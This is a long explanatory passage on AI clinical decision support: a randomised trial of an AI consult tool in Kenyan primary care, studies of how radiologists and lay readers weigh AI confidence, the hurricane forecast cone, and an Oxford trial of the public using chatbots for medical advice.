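*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), reports a trial of whether patients recovered better when clinical officers used the tool. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in all 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled over 9,600 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis.

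Research assistants called patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A case counted as a *treatment failure* if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Doctors who did not know the patient's group made the final decision on each case.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so chance could explain this result too.

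The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups drew patients from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the group without it. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was.

The notes did improve with the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that an expert panel would find the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher.

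### Why better decisions did not show up in outcomes

The trial's size is enough to explain the result. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, and few changes to routine care halve the failure rate. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A clinic network might well pay for that benefit when the model costs four cents a patient, but the trial was too small to establish it. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients.

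Many of the patients would also have recovered anyway. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, as saying that primary care deals largely with common conditions, many of which clear up without much treatment. Stopping an unnecessary antibiotic is better medicine, but it may make no difference to how a child with diarrhoea feels two weeks later.

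Other benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits the tool with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. "That child would have just gone home," she says. An infant sent home with such a defect might still seem well two weeks later, and the trial would then have recorded no failure. Even if the trial had counted a few cases like this, they would hardly have changed the overall failure rate.

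Clinicians also ignored some of the advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their choice unjustified in 72% of cases, so it must have faulted many who followed the advice only in part. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to follow the tool. More coaching might have produced a larger effect, although the 2025 study didn't find a clear difference in recovery either. In that study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 4.3% of the other patients said eight days after the visit that they were not feeling better.

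A less favourable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. The software let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into the record, and a copied sentence can make a plan look more thorough without changing what the patient receives. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in specific treatment measures, including antibiotic use for fever, malaria prescriptions, and the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed real improvements. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, which suggests some prescriptions changed.

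The outcome measure may count some good decisions as failures. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere for care than patients who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suspect that patients judge a visit partly by whether they got the medicine they wanted. If a clinician follows the tool and refuses an antibiotic, a dissatisfied patient may return with the same cough and count as a treatment failure.

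Finally, the control group was already familiar with the tool. Penda's clinicians had been able to use the button version in 2024, and the trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, so some officers in the control group had probably worked with the traffic light and learned from it. Colleagues in the same clinic could also share what they had learned. Both effects would make the groups more alike and hide part of any benefit.

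Researchers could partly separate these explanations by running the model on the control group's notes afterwards. They could then compare only the patients for whom it raised a red alert at the first check, when the advice was most likely to matter. They would need to account for officers who had learned to avoid red alerts, since their remaining alerts might concern harder cases.

### Pop-up, bell or button

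Penda's designs put the same kind of advice at different menu depths. A red warning has a depth of zero because its text opens on the screen where the clinician is working. A yellow warning has a depth of one because the clinician has to click the bell to read it. The 2024 version had a depth of two because the clinician had to press a button and then choose a type of advice.

The bell and the 2024 button differ in more than menu depth. The bell appears only when the model has found something, so a clinician who ignores it at least knows there is a warning to read. The 2024 button looked the same whether the clinician's plan was sound or dangerous.

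The bells often accompanied real mistakes. The panel in the 2025 study found these error rates, grouped by the colour of the last check:

| Last colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

More than half of the visits that ended with a yellow treatment warning contained a treatment error, a rate not far below that for red warnings. The error was not necessarily the one the warning described. Even so, the argument for leaving these warnings behind a bell icon depends more on the errors being less serious than on their being rare.

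Turning every bell into a pop-up could cause alert fatigue. In the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool received about 155,000 responses in about 20,600 visits, or seven to eight per visit. Many were green, but even two or three pop-ups per visit could lead clinicians to dismiss the red ones as well.

The closest test of this choice is the Vanderbilt trial, where clinicians chose an assessment about ten times as often with the pop-up as with the passive message. Even the passive message stated the risk in words before anyone clicked, unlike Penda's bell, so yellow warnings may go unread very often. But the Vanderbilt clinicians had to start a separate conversation about suicide, which is a bigger step than correcting a prescription, so the tenfold difference may not apply in Nairobi.

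Penda's experience also supports this, but it is weaker evidence. At most clinics, clinicians used the first version in about half of visits, while the second version checked every visit automatically. Korom and colleagues also cite earlier reviews in which clinicians followed automatic advice more often than advice they had to request. However, between the two versions Penda changed the timing, length and wording of the advice as well as its place on the screen. Comparing red alerts with yellow ones would not isolate the effect of placement either, because red alerts concern more serious problems and clinicians should act on them more often wherever they appear.

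A third display could separate the effect of interrupting clinicians from the effect of saving them a click. It would print a one-line reason beside the bell, such as "anaemia missing from diagnosis". The clinician could read it without clicking and carry on typing. Penda could randomly assign yellow warnings to the plain bell, the bell with a reason or a pop-up, and count how many errors clinicians corrected. It would also have to track how they responded to red alerts, in case the extra pop-ups made them less attentive to these more serious warnings.

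## Displayed confidence and how people read it

AI Consult's colours show clinicians how serious a problem may be, but not how likely the model is to be right about it. Other systems show their confidence as a percentage, in words or as a shaded area on a map. This should help people decide when to follow the advice, but they can misread an accurate display or combine it wrongly with what they already know.

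### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 100 with 90% confidence and 100 with 60% confidence. It gets 90 of the first group and 60 of the second right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it writes every answer in the same assured style and never states its confidence, so a reader gives each answer an 85% chance of being right. Only 150 of the 200 answers (75%) are right, so the reader is overconfident by ten percentage points.

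Researchers often measure such gaps with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Both of the model's gaps are zero. The reader has put all 200 answers in one group, so the reader's error is |0.85 − 0.75| = 0.10.

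The reader could become calibrated by lowering every estimate to 75%, but would still not know which answers to check. Knowing which to check takes *discrimination*, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. A common measure is the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for guessing. In the example, the model's AUC is 0.70 and the reader's is 0.5.

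Printing the percentages would solve both problems if readers simply adopted them, but experts usually have their own evidence and have to combine it with the model's number.

### Radiologists and an AI's probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well professionals do this. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each possible finding, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw the X-ray either alone or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and saw 50 examples of its output.

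Most of the radiologists read different patients with and without the AI. Another 68 read the same patients both ways, so the researchers could see how the AI's probabilities changed a person's estimate. Of these, 33 had at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The other 35 read each patient without the AI, then looked again with its probabilities.

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The main results cover two broad findings: abnormal opacity in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and surrounding area.

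The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its prediction with a radiologist's raised the AUC to 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's on average, but did not make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%.

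The average combines benefits and harms. The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when the probability it gave was in the middle range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own, but reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that a finding was absent.

Extra information should not make an ideal reasoner worse on average, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for errors in how the radiologists combined the evidence. They fitted this equation, in which the odds are the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

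log(final odds) = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

An ideal reasoner would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The equation also fitted best under the assumption that they treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray.

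#### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. A hazy patch on the X-ray is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. A radiologist who sees the patch multiplies the odds by four to get 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI detects the same patch and nothing else, so it also reports 31%. That number is correct, but it is based on evidence the radiologist has already counted. If the radiologist treats it as independent evidence and multiplies by four again, the odds become 16 to 9, or 64%.

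Suppose instead that the AI detected a separate sign of the same strength, which the radiologist missed. It still reports 31%, but the right conclusion is now 64%.

| | AI saw the same patch | AI saw a separate sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI's displayed probability | 31% | 31% |
| Correct conclusion | 31% | 64% |
| Radiologist who treats the AI as independent and gives it full weight | 64% | 64% |
| Radiologist with the estimated weights (0.26 and 0.88) | 41% | 41% |

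The display doesn't show the radiologist how much of the AI's evidence is new. Giving the AI too little weight reduces double counting when its evidence overlaps with what the radiologist has already considered, but underuses that evidence when it is new. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore help them use new evidence but worsen the double counting.

Ignoring the overlap can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the patch is so clear that the AI would normally report 60%, but it reports 31%. The low number is a reason for doubt, but someone who ignores the overlap will take it as support because 31% is well above the 10% of patients who have pneumonia.

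In 22.5% of the readings, ignoring the overlap would have moved the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, and estimates were 4.2 percentage points further from the standard with the AI than without it. In 25.1%, ignoring the overlap would have moved the estimate in the right direction without overshooting, and estimates were 9.5 points closer with the AI. In the rest, the direction was right but the estimate could overshoot, and estimates were 3.2 points further away with the AI. These gains and losses nearly cancel, which explains how the AI could change so many estimates without improving accuracy on average.

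The experiment varied whether radiologists saw the probabilities, not how the screen presented them, so it doesn't show that a different display would have prevented the errors. The comparison with an ideal reasoner is also demanding, because such a reasoner knows how often a finding is present when the AI reports, say, 30%. If the AI's percentages were somewhat inaccurate, radiologists who took them at face value would fall short of that standard even if they combined the evidence perfectly.

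### How far the radiology result extends

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed the same 227 radiologists across 15 findings. They were right 90.09% of the time without the AI and 90.61% with it, so the benefit was still small. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI. This suggests that people need to know their own reliability as well as the machine's. But this is only an association, and it was no longer statistically significant with a finer measure of calibration.

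*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, supports the explanation based on overlap. It models people who treat an AI's evidence as independent of their own. When the AI and the person know mostly different things, the AI helps despite this mistake. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, the person should work alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone. If that is right, a more accurate AI will not always solve double counting.

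Two of the radiology researchers later found a different reason why people give AI too little influence. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people judged whether statements were true or false with the help of calibrated probabilities from a language model. They again responded too little to the AI, but this time because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They gave the AI's probabilities about the right weight, whereas participants in the radiology experiment had given the AI too little. A designer would need to know which explanation applies, since more information about the AI's accuracy might help someone who underrates it but would do less for someone who overrates themselves.

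The radiology equation may not suit other displays either. It predicts that advice moves people's estimates most when they are near 50%. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people looked at photographs of faces and estimated how likely each person was to be over 21. They then saw an AI's advice, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimates. They revised most when they had been almost certain of the opposite, and hardly at all when the advice confirmed an already extreme estimate. Two simple alternatives to the radiology equation predicted these changes better. The participants were amateurs reading words, not experts reading probabilities, so the result does not refute the radiology estimates, but it does make it risky to assume that the same weights apply to another display.

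Experience may also change how people respond to an AI's findings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 real scans for blood clots in the lungs. The AI gave a yes-or-no verdict, with an orange alert and a heat map for suspected clots. Radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking, which would be automation bias. The rejection rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show who was right.

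People can also combine their knowledge with an AI's successfully. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of quiz questions correctly. The people alone got slightly more than a third right, and even picking the best AI on the team for each question would have scored about 75%. Most of the benefit came from people replacing their own wrong answers with an AI's correct ones. Making that switch is easier than the radiologists' task, because people who know little about a question have little evidence to count twice.

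### Language models and assured prose

A chatbot usually answers in sentences, without giving a percentage for its confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well such answers convey the model's own confidence. The researchers took that confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, which users do not normally see. They showed people the question and the model's explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Across the main experiments, 301 people judged 40 questions each. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-4o on trivia.

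| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models could distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well, but their readers did little better than guessing. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models were therefore right only 50–63% of the time, and readers had no way to know that the questions were unusually hard. The selection does not explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because they could have rated the doubtful answers as less likely to be right whatever the average was.

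#### Length and wording

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the model's stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34.

People trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of confidence. A designer who judged explanations by how much people trusted them would choose the longest, even though it didn't help people decide when to trust the model.

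The statements of confidence also had a strong effect on people's estimates, with "not sure" lowering them and "sure" raising them. To see what would happen if the wording matched the model's real confidence, the researchers reanalyzed the existing responses instead of running a new experiment. They kept only those in which an unsure model had happened to sound unsure, a moderately confident one somewhat sure, and a confident one sure. In this selection, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than readers of the ordinary explanations had.

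However, the matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions. They mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, their own choice was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answer they rejected.

The rewording sometimes changed the content of the explanation as well as its tone. One question was about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity". When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which makes no sense for carts that are stuck together. A product could avoid this by leaving the explanation unchanged and displaying the confidence separately.

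Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the models write more confidently than their own probabilities justify. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model may also tend to follow an answer with text that supports it. They tested neither idea, and all three models are now several generations old, so the gaps may differ in current chatbots. The effect of length on readers probably depends less on the model.

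### The hurricane forecast cone

The US National Hurricane Center shows the public how confident it is in a storm forecast by drawing a cone on a map. The cone covers the probable path of the storm's centre over the next five days. To make it, the Center draws a circle around the forecast position at each of several times and joins the circles (National Hurricane Center, 2026). Each circle is just large enough to contain two-thirds of the Center's forecast errors from the previous five years. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius is 39 nautical miles at one day ahead, 95 at three days and 200 at five.

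The cone shows where the storm's centre is likely to go, but people misread it as the area in danger. Wind and flooding can reach far beyond the centre, so a town outside the cone can suffer badly even if the forecast is perfect. The centre itself should also fall outside a given circle about one time in three. The cone widens because forecasts are less accurate further ahead, not because the storm will grow. Since the circles for each forecast time are the same size for every Atlantic storm that season, a wide cone does not mean forecasters are unusually unsure about this one.

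The cone therefore gives a calibrated forecast of where the storm's centre will go, but most people want to know whether they are in danger. The agency's 2026 announcement doesn't report how often people confuse the two, or whether anyone has stayed at home because of it. On that evidence, the cone is a plausible but unproven example of a failure caused by the interface.

#### Better forecasts and smaller cones

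AI now contributes to these forecasts. Fine Day Radio's *National Hurricane Center Unveils New Forecast Cone for 2026 Hurricane Season* mentions expanded use of AI among the government's efforts to modernise them.

More accurate forecasts could make the misreading more dangerous. The agency sizes the cone from its recent errors, so better forecasts shrink it. In 2026, most Atlantic circles became 4–8% smaller. If the official five-day errors fell by 30%, the largest circle would eventually shrink from 200 nautical miles to about 140. The storm's winds would reach just as far, but more of the people in their path would be outside the cone.

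#### The 2026 graphics

One of the National Hurricane Center's two changes was to add inland tropical storm and hurricane warnings to the standard cone graphic, which previously showed them only along the coast. People can now use the warnings to see whether their area is at risk, instead of inferring it from the cone. The center says that users strongly supported the change and that social science research recommended it. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether people make safer decisions.

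The second change is an experimental cone that the agency published alongside the standard one during the 2026 season. It uses ellipses instead of circles, because a forecast can be wrong about a storm's speed and direction by different amounts. Each ellipse's dimensions come from the 90th percentile of the errors in speed and in direction. The National Hurricane Center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* says that the storm's centre should therefore stay within each ellipse 90% of the time.

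If the agency simply uses the two percentiles as the ellipse's half-widths, fewer than 90% of storms would stay inside it, because a storm has to be within the limits for both speed and direction. If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the figure would be about 74%. The agency may adjust the ellipses to reach 90%, but it does not mention this in its explanation. It could check the figure by counting how many past storms stayed inside.

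Even a true 90% cone would show only where the storm's centre might go. People would also have to learn what its edge means, and the agency's maps already use different standards. The standard cone leaves out a third of past errors, while the agency's flooding map shows water levels with only a 10% chance of being exceeded. A place just outside the shaded area may therefore be fairly safe if the map shows flooding, but still at considerable risk if it shows the cone.

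### Comparing the displays

Displaying confidence can improve decisions only if people have a better option when the model is unsure. The model from the start of this section gave 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%. Suppose a reader accepts every 90% answer and replaces every 60% answer with one from another source, which is equally reliable whether the model is right or wrong. The table shows the reader's chance of deciding correctly when the model is right (*f*) and when it is wrong (*o*).

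| What the reader does | f | o | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 1.00 | 0.00 | 75% |
| Replaces doubtful answers, using a source that is right 80% of the time | 0.92 | 0.64 | 85% |
| Replaces doubtful answers, using a source that is right 35% of the time | 0.74 | 0.28 | 62.5% |

When readers have a good alternative to the model's answer, displaying confidence hurts them a little when the model is right and helps them much more when it is wrong. Readers who can only guess would do better to accept the doubtful answers too. This fits the Steyvers study, whose participants recognised the doubtful answers more easily but could not improve on them. A chatbot that says it is unsure should therefore also suggest a reliable source or a person to ask.

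In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people who saw the AI's probabilities were more accurate than people without AI. They did about as well when the AI gave only one of three levels, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", so precise percentages may add little beyond a few clear categories. When the AI was confident, people who saw its probability were still less accurate than the AI alone, because they overruled it too often. In the radiology experiment, seeing a mid-range probability made people less accurate.

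The best amount of detail also depends on whether the person knows anything the AI doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky describe a 2025 study by Dreyfuss and Hoong in which a binary recommendation worked better than showing the full probability. The AI in that study had all the information people had, so they had little reason to overrule it.

Phrases such as "not sure" are easy to understand and change how much people trust an answer, but they help only if they match the model's actual confidence. A recommendation shown without a confidence level, like Patriot's missile symbol, looks the same whether it is right or wrong. In the experiment with faces, Kovach and colleagues found the same pattern of responses whether the AI was right or wrong. Such phrases are also imprecise. On the radiologists' slider, "possible" meant a probability between 50% and 70%, but many people would also call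 a 20% chance possible. Putting the number beside the word would remove that ambiguity.

Broad categories can hide important differences too. Until 2026 the National Hurricane Center used a yellow X for every weather disturbance with less than a 30% chance of becoming a tropical storm, even when the chance was close to zero. It now uses a grey X for disturbances it does not expect to develop.

**Frequencies.** A display could present the score as a frequency, such as "31 of 100 patients with this AI score had pneumonia". This makes clear what the percentage refers to and may stop people from treating a moderate score as a diagnosis. But it would not prevent double counting, because the radiologist still would not know whether the score already reflected the same patch. The frequency of pneumonia among patients with both the patch and that score would be more useful. None of the experiments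 described here compared frequencies with percentages, so the effect of using frequencies on *f* and *o* remains an open question.

**Showing confidence only when it is low** draws attention to the doubtful answers without adding a number to every screen. But people may assume that unmarked answers are certain. In the example, ten of the 100 unmarked answers are wrong, and nothing prompts the reader to check them. The warning can also make people reject doubtful answers that are right, which is harmful if they have no good alternative.

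The radiology results point to the opposite policy of hiding the AI's prediction when it is unsure. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to divide cases between radiologists and the AI. If missing a disease is harmful enough, their preferred system involves a radiologist in about half of the cases, and in most of those the radiologist works without seeing the AI's prediction. Both this policy and the advice for chatbots can make sense, because radiologists can examine the X-ray themselves, so an uncertain prediction may only distract them. Someone who asks a chatbot usually sees the answer even when it is doubtful, so they need to know about the doubt. Hospitals would still have to test hiding uncertain predictions, because radiologists might learn that a missing prediction means a difficult case and read it differently.

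Designers could exaggerate the AI's confidence to offset people's reluctance to follow it, and *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) argues that this kind of distortion can improve results. Exaggeration could raise *f* among people who give the AI too little weight, but it would probably lower *o*, and people who later learn about it may stop believing the display.

Changing the AI itself may reduce double counting more than changing the display. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggests training AI tools to focus on information that people aren't already using. The tools' evidence would then be largely independent of people's own, and people could safely treat it that way. Such a tool might be less accurate on its own than one trained to find everything. If so, developers who tested only the AI would reject the version that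 helped radiologists more.

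## Chatbots that know the diagnosis and users who miss it

Radiologists can check an AI's prediction against the X-ray, but someone who asks a chatbot about a stomach pain usually has no medical training and must decide which symptoms to mention, then judge the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people manage this in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. When the researchers gave three language models the full description of a case, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models named one in at most 34.5% of cases, less often than people without a chatbot.

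### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, which could be self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. The scenarios included details that did not matter, so participants had to pick out the ones that did. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions they would consider for each scenario. Their combined lists became the standard for a "relevant" condition.

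Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, the last of which searches the internet before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website, often the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses. Participants chose a course of action and named all the conditions they considered relevant. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

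They also gave each scenario directly to each model 60 times, with the same two questions. This comparison was not in the plan they registered before the trial. They added it later to help explain the results.

The published text does not state how often the control group identified relevant conditions, but heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* puts the figure at 47%.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
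|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | 34.5% or less | 44.2% or less |
| People without a chatbot | 47% | About 43% |

The control group was also more likely to name a dangerous condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing where to seek care, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. In a short summary of their work, Bean and colleagues write that "people are better off not using chatbots". The trial supports this for naming a condition, but not for choosing where to seek care.

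People who had used GPT-4o were still more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. A company that judged its chatbot by users' willingness to recommend it would have missed the problem.

### Calculating the two losses

University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* calls the problem a "two-way communication breakdown". The trial's researchers searched every conversation for the conditions the chatbot mentioned, which makes it possible to estimate how much information was lost in each direction. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations.

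For the share of users who named a relevant condition in their final answers, the paper's text gives only an upper limit of 34.5% for all three models. In other published results, the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If 47% of the control group succeeded, the chatbot users must have averaged between 33% and 34%. Since none of the three chatbot groups exceeded 34.5%, none can have been much below 30%.

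| Model | Named by the model alone | Mentioned in conversation | Named in users' final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 30–34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 30–34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 30–34.5% |

With GPT-4o, the loss from user to model was 29 percentage points (94.7 − 65.7). The loss from model to user was at least 31 points (65.7 − 34.5). The same figures can be written as a product, using the upper limit for the final answers:

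0.947 × 0.694 × 0.525 = 0.345

GPT-4o could name a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases. In conversations with users, it named one at 69.4% of that rate, and users' final answers included one at 52.5% of the rate in conversations. When GPT-4o did mention a relevant condition, users probably included one in their final answers less than 52.5% of the time, because some participants will have named one from their own knowledge when GPT-4o had not.

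The product also shows roughly what each repair would be worth. If users had described every case fully but handled the replies as before, 0.947 × 0.525, or about 50%, would have named a relevant condition. That is hardly better than the control group. If they had described their cases as before but kept every relevant condition that GPT-4o mentioned, the share would have been 65.7%. (This supposes that the two factors are independent. In practice, a fuller description might also produce a reply that is easier to use.)

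### From user to model

To see why conversations went wrong, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, though in seven of those the user added more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to be the users' fault. But the 16 transcripts were counted because their first messages were incomplete, and some of those conversations may still have ended well.

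In one transcript, the scenario described gallstones. The participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but not where the pain was or how often it came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. Those details were in the written scenario, but the participant apparently did not realise they mattered. Doctors get such details by interviewing the patient, whereas a chatbot's empty text box doesn't show users what to include.

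Missing symptoms may not account for the whole 29 points. When the researchers tested the models alone, they asked for the relevant conditions, whereas a participant might ask only what to do next, or ask a narrow question such as "Could this be related to stress?" One participant deliberately withheld information to test whether the chatbot's suggestions were right. GPT-4o might have named a relevant condition in some of these conversations if the user had asked for the possible causes.

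This part of the loss does not meet the definition of an interface-induced failure, because without the decisive symptom the chatbot has no correct output to display. The remedy is to collect the information differently.

### From model to user

The loss from model to user fits the definition better, because a relevant condition was already on the screen. But the chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right 34% of the time, so participants chose only slightly better than chance.

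The scoring rule makes this loss look somewhat worse than it was. It didn't penalize wrong answers, so a participant who copied down every condition GPT-4o mentioned would have scored 65.7% without understanding them. Most people tried to narrow the list, which is sensible in real life, and some discarded the right condition. But the control group was scored the same way and still did better.

An ordinary chat doesn't show which suggestions are strong and which are weak. Two participants who were asked to explain their choices seemed to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one answered that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Long replies may have made the problem worse, since they increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

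Some participants noticed errors. In a scenario about renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the user steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion. Other errors were easy to spot but may have undermined trust in the rest of the advice. One chatbot recommended that a participant in the UK call a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line.

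### Where the models were wrong

The models were much less reliable at choosing what to do than at identifying what the condition might be. Alone, GPT-4o chose the right course of action in 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%. A person who followed Llama 3 exactly would have gone to the wrong place, or wrongly stayed at home, about half the time. Llama 3's users did slightly worse than the model alone, but the difference could be due to chance. A better interface might have raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's users by about 20 percentage points, but it could have done little for Llama 3's users.

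This makes the Oxford trial a weaker example of a correct model with an unsuccessful user. A patient with a bleed around the brain is harmed by staying at home, whether or not they can name the condition. The models' own errors caused much of the problem with deciding whether to stay at home.

The best-known pair of conversations in the trial involves such a bleed, in a scenario where a 20-year-old man suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. One participant told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room. Another participant reported the same symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever. GPT-4o recommended going to the emergency room, because the cause could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

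Bean and colleagues present the two replies as an example of inconsistency, but also note that only the second participant mentioned the sudden onset. Sudden onset is medically important, so it was reasonable for the second reply to be more urgent. GPT-4o's mistake was to reassure the first participant without asking how the headache had started. You could count this as missing input or as wrong output, depending on whether you expect a medical chatbot to ask.

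In other conversations, the models clearly had enough information but still made mistakes. Twice, a model gave a correct answer and then added incorrect ones when the user supplied more detail. In two cases, a model focused too heavily on a single minor term in the user's message, once "Saudi Arabia" and once "pre-eclampsia", a complication of pregnancy.

The scenarios were also fictional, and nobody was harmed. Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher, told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. They know their own pain better than a stranger's, which should help them describe it. But they may be frightened or in a hurry, and nobody has written down their symptoms for them.

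### Exam questions and simulated users

Developers usually test medical chatbots without involving patients. Bean and colleagues checked whether two common kinds of test would have revealed the problem.

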